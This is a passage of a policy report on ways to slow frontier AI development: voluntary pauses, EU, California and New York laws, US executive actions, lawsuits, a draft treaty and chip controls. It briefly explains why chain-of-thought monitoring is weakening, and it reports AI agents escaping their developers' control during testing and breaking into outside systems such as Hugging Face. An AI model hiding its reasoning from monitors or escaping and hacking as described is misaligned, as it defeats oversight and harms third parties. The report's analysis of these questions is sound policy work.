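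His most specific worry is about reading a model's chain of thought, OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models. As long as training rewards only the result, a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down. This third problem is a direct result of scaling, since the same training that makes a model smarter leaves less for a monitor to read.

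Pachocki also considers the strongest argument for continuing quickly to be that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He accepts that this need is real but not that it excuses recklessness. Meanwhile, he writes, OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. So one of the people with most influence over OpenAI's research thinks that the whole field should probably slow down and that his own company must not fall behind. That gives him good reason to want rules that bind everyone, and he proposes turning documents like the Preparedness Framework into widely mandated standards, enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

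Some staff at Anthropic were blunter that month, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him but stayed. Hubinger's support is stronger evidence about the company because he heads its alignment science and almost certainly knows its safeguards. It is harder to tell whether such statements slow anything. One resignation has little effect on a large company. If many researchers were willing to leave over the same decision, a developer would have to take that into account, since it can't easily replace them.

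Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of working against state proposals for compulsory outside audits. The accusation is uncomfortable because Pachocki calls for something close to such audits in his essay. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also wrote that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company might sincerely want one federal rule and oppose differing state rules. But if it helps defeat the state rules and no federal rule follows, it will be left with only its own promises.

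### Who decides when a pause ends

The events of 2026 can be read as proof that companies will restrain themselves. OpenAI stopped profitable work, during fierce competition, because its staff thought the work was unsafe. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman said in August that "it is a good time to slow down", and the company paused again a month later over an incident that did little harm. A developer that cared only about winning would probably have fixed the fault and kept the run going.

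The other reading is that a self-imposed pause lasts only as long as the company wishes. OpenAI itself set the condition for restarting in September, and decided six days after announcing the pause that it had met the condition. Its framework required it to slow down over Astra, but OpenAI can rewrite the framework and was already doing so.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and new regulation, and might damage the developer's own systems. Airlines ground planes after a crash for similar reasons. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault that could soon hurt it, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that is several years away or would fall mostly on other people.

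Anthropic's record supports the second reading. In February the company weakened its written commitment to pause, but that autumn it delayed its next pretraining run anyway. The policy's wording evidently did not cause the delay, and it probably would not have stopped Anthropic's leaders from starting the run in October if they had wanted to.

The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, even though the delays were real. Anthropic's delay, which is due to last until at least January, may soon provide a harder test. If the company still has doubts about safety then, while its rivals are training, it will lose far more by waiting longer than OpenAI lost in September, when its pause lasted 11 days at most.

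## Laws, government orders and lawsuits

A company can't lift a law or a court order the way it can end its own pause. Governments already have several ways to bind frontier developers, and states and private groups have asked the courts for more. Most of these affect what a company can sell or must disclose, and none is known to have stopped a training run.

| Instrument | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? | Does it require disclosure? |
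|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| US export controls on a model | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026 | Yes, if they win | Yes, if they win | Not its main aim |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Yes, or set conditions on it, if they win | Possibly | Possibly |

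### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts the heaviest duties on developers of large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 50 times that many, while the K2 flagship's pretraining took about a fifth as many. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a run will cross it. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

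These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and make a company restrict or withdraw it in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months, but it did not propose changing the start dates for the largest models.

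Developers who tell the Commission about a training run don't need its permission to continue. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, an exemption that may soon matter. After AI agents hacked outside organisations, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious argument that it doesn't, because its agents escaped during testing. The Commission could reply that, under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the main pretraining run.

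California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which gives officials some information about models that the public never sees.

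SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. This gives promises like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework some legal force in California, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

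New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after reaching a deal to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

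None of these three laws requires permission to train a model, and no leading AI power appears to require a licence to do so. An American legislature probably came closest with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers write a safety plan and build in a way to shut a model down before they started training it. The bill didn't require a permit, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. China is stricter, but about releasing models rather than training them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's registration process has turned into a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products people can use.

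### The summer of 2026

The United States came closest to licensing AI through a series of government actions that began with a voluntary scheme. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

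Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and to help select those partners. Press accounts usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order sets the period before the earlier, limited release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing a model.

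Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had disabled both for everyone. The order covered only foreigners, but a company with millions of online customers can't easily tell which of them are foreign.

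OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The company also wrote that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk consultancy.

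Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as it had promised in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

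The public therefore lost access to Anthropic's models for 19 days, and got GPT-5.6 at least 12 days later than OpenAI had intended. These delays were similar to those OpenAI imposed on itself later in the summer, except that neither company could have ended them alone.

After that, the government took a larger part in deciding who gets early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme that gave selected organisations access to their best hacking models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun dictating who could join.

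### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. It didn't publish the framework but gave staff from the leading AI companies an overview at the White House. Techdirt, quoting Axios, reports that the tests cover cyber abilities and that the framework will reportedly exclude open models.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued to see the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The government's list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration had reached an agreement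 with the nonprofit in September but still declined to hand over the key documents.

The federal centre that tests AI models is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press learned that the White House had asked some of the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). Whether the testers answer to the president's staff matters a good deal if test results can delay a release.

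### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its August paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now licenses frontier AI without admitting it. A licensing authority decides what standards a product has to meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it, and Conner thinks the administration now decides all three. In his view, no single step created this system, but the export controls worked as a threat. He considers OpenAI's agreement two weeks later "voluntary" in name only, because the company had just seen the government take a rival's best products off the market.

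People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says that as soon as Trump signed the order, its author predicted it would lead to involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. It adds that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

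There are good arguments that the framework isn't mandatory. The order explicitly rules out licensing, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases. Nobody has shown that a developer who ignored the framework would break any law. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without a statute, and expects courts to block any attempt.

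The legal argument is strong against the June order but weaker against the export controls, because those rely on powers the government already had. The controls might also have failed in court, but Lutnick withdrew them after 18 days, which gave a court little time to decide. A company losing sales every day may prefer adding safeguards to suing, so a threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it.

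"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to the strongest models in June and July. It is harder to defend as a description of a permanent system, because the evidence for that is mostly two cases and a document that critics haven't seen. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an October follow-up for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

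Secrecy also makes this kind of restriction less useful for safety. A developer can't plan to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Conner notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". He accepts that the June action may still have been justified. He proposes a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the restriction.

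The export controls did not stop Anthropic from training a successor to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or its American staff from using the two models to help. The controls had required a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, in Lutnick's words, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. They also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so in principle they could have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers away from the models.

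### The lawsuit to stop frontier training

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on that day, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No law or order had done this. The nonprofits also want the judge to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research towards more capable ones by themselves, which would prevent OpenAI from using the automated researcher it hopes to have by 2028.

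The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

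The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, the kind of claim people bring against a factory that poisons a river. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits object in particular to companies treating their own dangerous products as inevitable. They have a reason to object in nuisance law, under which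 a factory owner usually can't defend pollution by saying that a competitor would have caused it anyway.

These plaintiffs may not be able to sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, and nobody can show a loss from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits say instead that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. To win, the plaintiffs would also have to convince a court that building AGI is itself unlawful, although no statute forbids it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about such suits.

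A judge who sided with the nonprofits would have to define "more capable". Models with the same score on Epoch AI's index can perform very differently on real work, so a new model could be better than its predecessor by one measure and worse by another. The order would also leave developers outside the case free to continue, including the Chinese ones. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The suit could restrict training more than anything else in American law, but it seems unlikely to succeed in full.

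### What the states want from OpenAI

The states' lawsuits are narrower, which probably gives them a better chance. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. Stan (2026) writes in *Stop calling it safe* that on 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new models "without independent guardrails". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

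OpenAI answered Florida's motion for an injunction by pointing out that it had paused training of its most capable models. It had announced the pause three days before Florida filed the motion, so the lawsuit did not cause it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, while the motion was still undecided. A voluntary pause can help a company argue that a court order is unnecessary, and it is much less of a burden than an order if it lasts only a week.

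Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A strict reading of that condition might stop the work altogether, because Pachocki himself says that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

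California's attorney general has filed the lawsuit that deals most directly with how OpenAI trains and tests its models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

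An attorney general doesn't have to show that the state lost money, so this case avoids the nonprofits' first difficulty. It also concerns things that have already happened. A judge could reasonably order OpenAI to keep its test environments off the internet, or to let outsiders inspect them, without deciding whether AGI will end the world. Such an order would put conditions on training but not stop it. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, perhaps partly because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident mainly if somebody dies or gets hurt.

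Courts can also make it harder for developers to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, a difficulty Amodei had foreseen. If this suit succeeded, each company would have one more reason to keep developing AI while the others did.

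### Trump, the states and the new Congress

President Trump has been inconsistent about regulation. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the companies' voluntary accord on safety checks. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

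His administration's actions are a better guide to its policy than his remarks. It has mostly left training alone, asked companies to police themselves, and intervened in some releases when officials were worried about hacking. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy" because it shapes the industry without setting out any rules.

The administration has also tried to get rid of the states' AI rules. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect a few weeks later. The companies would generally prefer one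 national rule. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Florida by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

The public seems to favour more caution than the companies or the president do, but poll answers depend on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll on superhuman AI, published that October, 64% said it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

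Neither result shows a majority for stopping AI now. Gallup asked about safety rules that would slow development somewhat, which many people would accept without wanting a pause. The institute, which campaigns for restrictions, reached its 64% by combining people who would wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban. Neither organization asked what the United States should do if China kept developing AI. Both polls came before AI agents began breaking into companies' and governments' systems, so they may understate current support for rules.

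Democrats won back control of Congress in November and take over in January. Swenson reports that they are stressing the need to regulate AI. A new law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, so a legal limit on training looks unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or another serious incident changes minds in Congress. Rules on release and disclosure have a better chance, partly because Trump's officials have already acted on releases. Conner describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a proper system.

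Any licensing law would probably also face a free-speech challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime either way.

Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described Democrats' sustained but unsuccessful push for answers. Democrats will chair the committees from January and can then issue subpoenas, so the election's first effect may be to let them read the seven-page framework, dated 31 July.

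## Agreements between states and control of chips

A law or court order binds only developers in its jurisdiction. Bessent opposes a pause because China would carry on, and no American statute can change that. But the two governments could agree to stop together. In the race game, mutual restraint is stable if both sides fear the danger enough and each expects the other to keep its word, so an agreement has to give each side good reason to expect that.

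To work, an agreement between states needs something inspectors can count, a way to count it in a country that may be cheating, and a penalty that outweighs the gains from cheating. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left much less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" tests would have. Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it, so proposals for AI usually limit compute rather than capabilities.

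### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out such a treaty almost clause by clause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their draft would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, but let people go on using existing models. It sets these limits on training:

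| Operations in the training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | Chinchilla, 6 × 10²³ |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | K2 flagship, 2.1 × 10²⁴; Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Over 10²³, on a model older than the treaty | Banned | A large new round of reinforcement learning |

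For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. The run could use only methods from an approved list, and two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would both have to approve it in writing.

The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into such facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Small clusters would not offer a quick way around the ban, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations.

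Clusters somewhat larger than that are the main difficulty. About 110 H100s, costing about $3.4 million, could reach the limit in nine months. They would draw about 120 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite. Inspectors could easily find a data centre big enough to train another Grok 4, but to enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ they would have to know where nearly every chip was. Tracking new chips is feasible because only a handful of firms make them. To find chips already sold, the draft relies on sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity use and whistleblowers.

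Arms control offers encouraging precedents. Inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities and have confirmed the destruction of most of the 97 chemical weapons plants that countries have declared. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues think a single such failure could be fatal with superintelligence.

The penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. These penalties might work against a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Those two would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Because the council approves special inspections and acts only by consensus, either country could apparently block a special inspection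 of itself under the draft's current wording. The other could still use its spies and satellites, and could threaten to leave the treaty and start racing again. Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked in much the same way, with each side checking on the other.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They wrote it for the models of 2025, and wanted countries to stop before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous just to run. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so a treaty signed now would probably need to control how people run the strongest models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

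### What Trump and Xi agreed

The draft could be introduced in stages, starting with measures to build trust, and diplomacy has so far reached roughly that first stage. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI, the first such talks under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington for three days in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. Afterwards the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States also announced a continuing dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The White House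 said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

An incident channel wouldn't delay any training run, but it could prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, the US government could quickly explain that it was an accident, not an attack. Regular use of the channel would also give each government some practice in judging whether the other is telling the truth.

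They met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. On the 19th, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to tackle its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump also said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

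Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target, or only approves the software's recommendations.

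The two governments have announced no limits on training and no commitments that could be verified or enforced. The talks weaken Bessent's argument a little, because China's leader, Xi Jinping, has repeatedly called in public for cooperation on safety, while the American president has refused global rules. But Xi hasn't offered to pause either, and he loses little by asking for restraint while Chinese companies are behind.

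### A ban on one path

A narrower treaty might be easier to reach. In February 2026 Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that preventing AI from learning continually on the job might be one way to keep it safe, since a model whose weights never change is easier to keep aligned. He was very sceptical that a treaty could block one path of AI development and leave others open, but said the idea "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

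Each country would give up less under such a ban than under a halt, especially if Amodei is right that AGI may not need continual learning. But the ban would block the most important step if Sutskever is right that AGI does need it, and both countries would then be much more tempted to cheat.

Verification would be awkward in either case. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of a model's weights on two dates to see whether they had changed. But developers already retrain their models every few months, so the treaty would have to limit how often they could do so. It would also have to cover models that run on customers' own computers, which inspectors would not be monitoring.

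### Export controls

A government can also slow another country's developers without their agreement by blocking chip sales to them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A US rule against such rentals took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were at the Shenzhen summit.

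Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the US rule requires anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it makes an exception for American companies.

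"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for nine months, those chips could do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough computing without a licence to pretrain the K2 flagship three times. This is only about a seventieth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

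The effect on Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, could be large. The Business Times reported in November, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot might keep some access by getting licences or staying under the limit. But an extra six months per release would be a longer delay than any of OpenAI's pauses caused, and Moonshot could not end it by itself.

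### Whether chip controls slow the race or speed it up

Amodei strongly supports export controls. He told Patel in February that the case for them was very clear and that the United States kept selling chips to China only because there was so much money in it. He expects countries to negotiate rules for powerful AI eventually and wants democracies to have the stronger hand when they do. He also worries that two countries with equally powerful AI might each be sure of winning a war. (The controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors too, so his company has a commercial interest in them.)

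Patel objected that trade makes both sides richer, and that engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had left a billion people better off even though its government stayed authoritarian. Amodei replied that the United States could sell China the medicines that AI discovers without selling it data centres.

Another objection is that the controls speed up the race inside China. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported broad agreement among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. This is plausible over several years, because Chinese chipmakers have a captive market if their customers can't buy from Nvidia. In the short run, Moonshot's expected delay suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's, or that there aren't enough of them.

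The controls may speed up American developers too. In 2025 Amodei argued that a lead over China would give democracies time to make AI safe, but developers have to use the time for that purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the November rule, describes its aims in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as protecting national security and promoting the adoption of American technology. The bureau mentions no plan to slow AI development at home. If American companies spend the extra time building stronger models, the rule slows the developers who are behind without slowing those at the frontier.

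A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, has published a more efficient form of attention that anyone can now use. Export controls that encourage such work could therefore help all developers do more with the same chips, including any trying to stay under a treaty's limit.

### How long a compute cap would last

If progress toward AGI depends mainly on scale, restricting chips is a good way to slow it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are expensive and which few companies can make. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year.

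Suppose a certain capability takes R operations with today's methods, the legal limit is K, and better methods divide the compute needed by g each year. A legal run can reach that capability after

t = log(R/K) / log(g) years.

The usual estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and Scher and colleagues also use it. At that rate, the 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to stay as strict as it was at the start. Their draft restricts research as well as computing mainly for this reason.

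Researchers disagree about whether algorithms improve this fast for everyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the two possibilities using a straight line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b.

A new method that raises b helps every developer equally. One that raises k makes the line steeper, so it helps most in the largest runs, which a cap would forbid. The 2024 study fitted formulas to existing results and found that steepening had made little difference. But most of the largest models are also among the newest, so the effects of size and date are hard to separate this way.

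Gundlach and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from controlled experiments. They estimate that frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained much less, closer to what they gained from better hardware. They suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, could also slow algorithmic progress, partly because nobody can discover what works at large scale without large training runs.

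*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the 2025 evidence conclusive, which is too strong for an extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million parameters. The paper also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they get too far ahead of the available compute. In that case, a cap on compute would remain effective indefinitely, even if AI took over AI research.

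Algorithms may also be improving much faster than this. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add a factor of three, progress is equivalent to 15 times more compute each year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving twice as fast as before, without faster growth in compute. Under the straight-line formula, that is equivalent to 15², or 225, times more compute a year. Chips provide a factor of five, which leaves 45 for algorithms and everything else. This figure is very uncertain, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast would give about 7 to 675.

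The table shows how long a cap of 10²⁴ operations would last at three rates. The slowest, 1.5, is about the rate at which chips improve for a given price. It represents the small developers that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Until a legal run matches Grok 4 | Until it matches a run 1,000 times larger than Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 years | 32 years |
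| 3 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 45 | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |

The rate of progress matters more than the exact cap. Making the cap ten times stricter adds about six years at the slowest rate, two years at the middle one and only seven months at the fastest. If a treaty stopped research, progress would probably be close to the slowest rate. If companies could keep using thousands of AI agents to look for better methods, a cap on training alone might last only a few years.

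Even the slow rate could be too optimistic, because one model can learn from another's demonstrations, as the K2 flagship did. Existing models would stay in use under the draft treaty, so developers could pass some of these models' abilities to new ones through fairly small, legal training runs.

The draft also fails to cover scaffolds, because its definition of frontier methods leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. If Zhang and colleagues are right that today's models are "mismanaged geniuses", developers could make large gains by organising existing models better, without a training run that inspectors could stop.

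### If AGI needs a new idea

Scher and colleagues think a design other than deep learning would probably need far less compute, in which case the limits they propose would not contain it. The known alternatives don't clearly support this, since LeCun's and Silver's approaches also benefit from a lot of compute. A cap on chips would slow both researchers too, unless one of them found a much more efficient method.

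The experiments needed to find the idea may be too small for chip inspectors to notice. If Sutskever's guess about the original transformer experiments is right, each of them would have fitted into a cluster that the draft treaty does not require anyone to declare. Only the ban on research could have stopped them, and enforcing that ban means monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose checking on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work.

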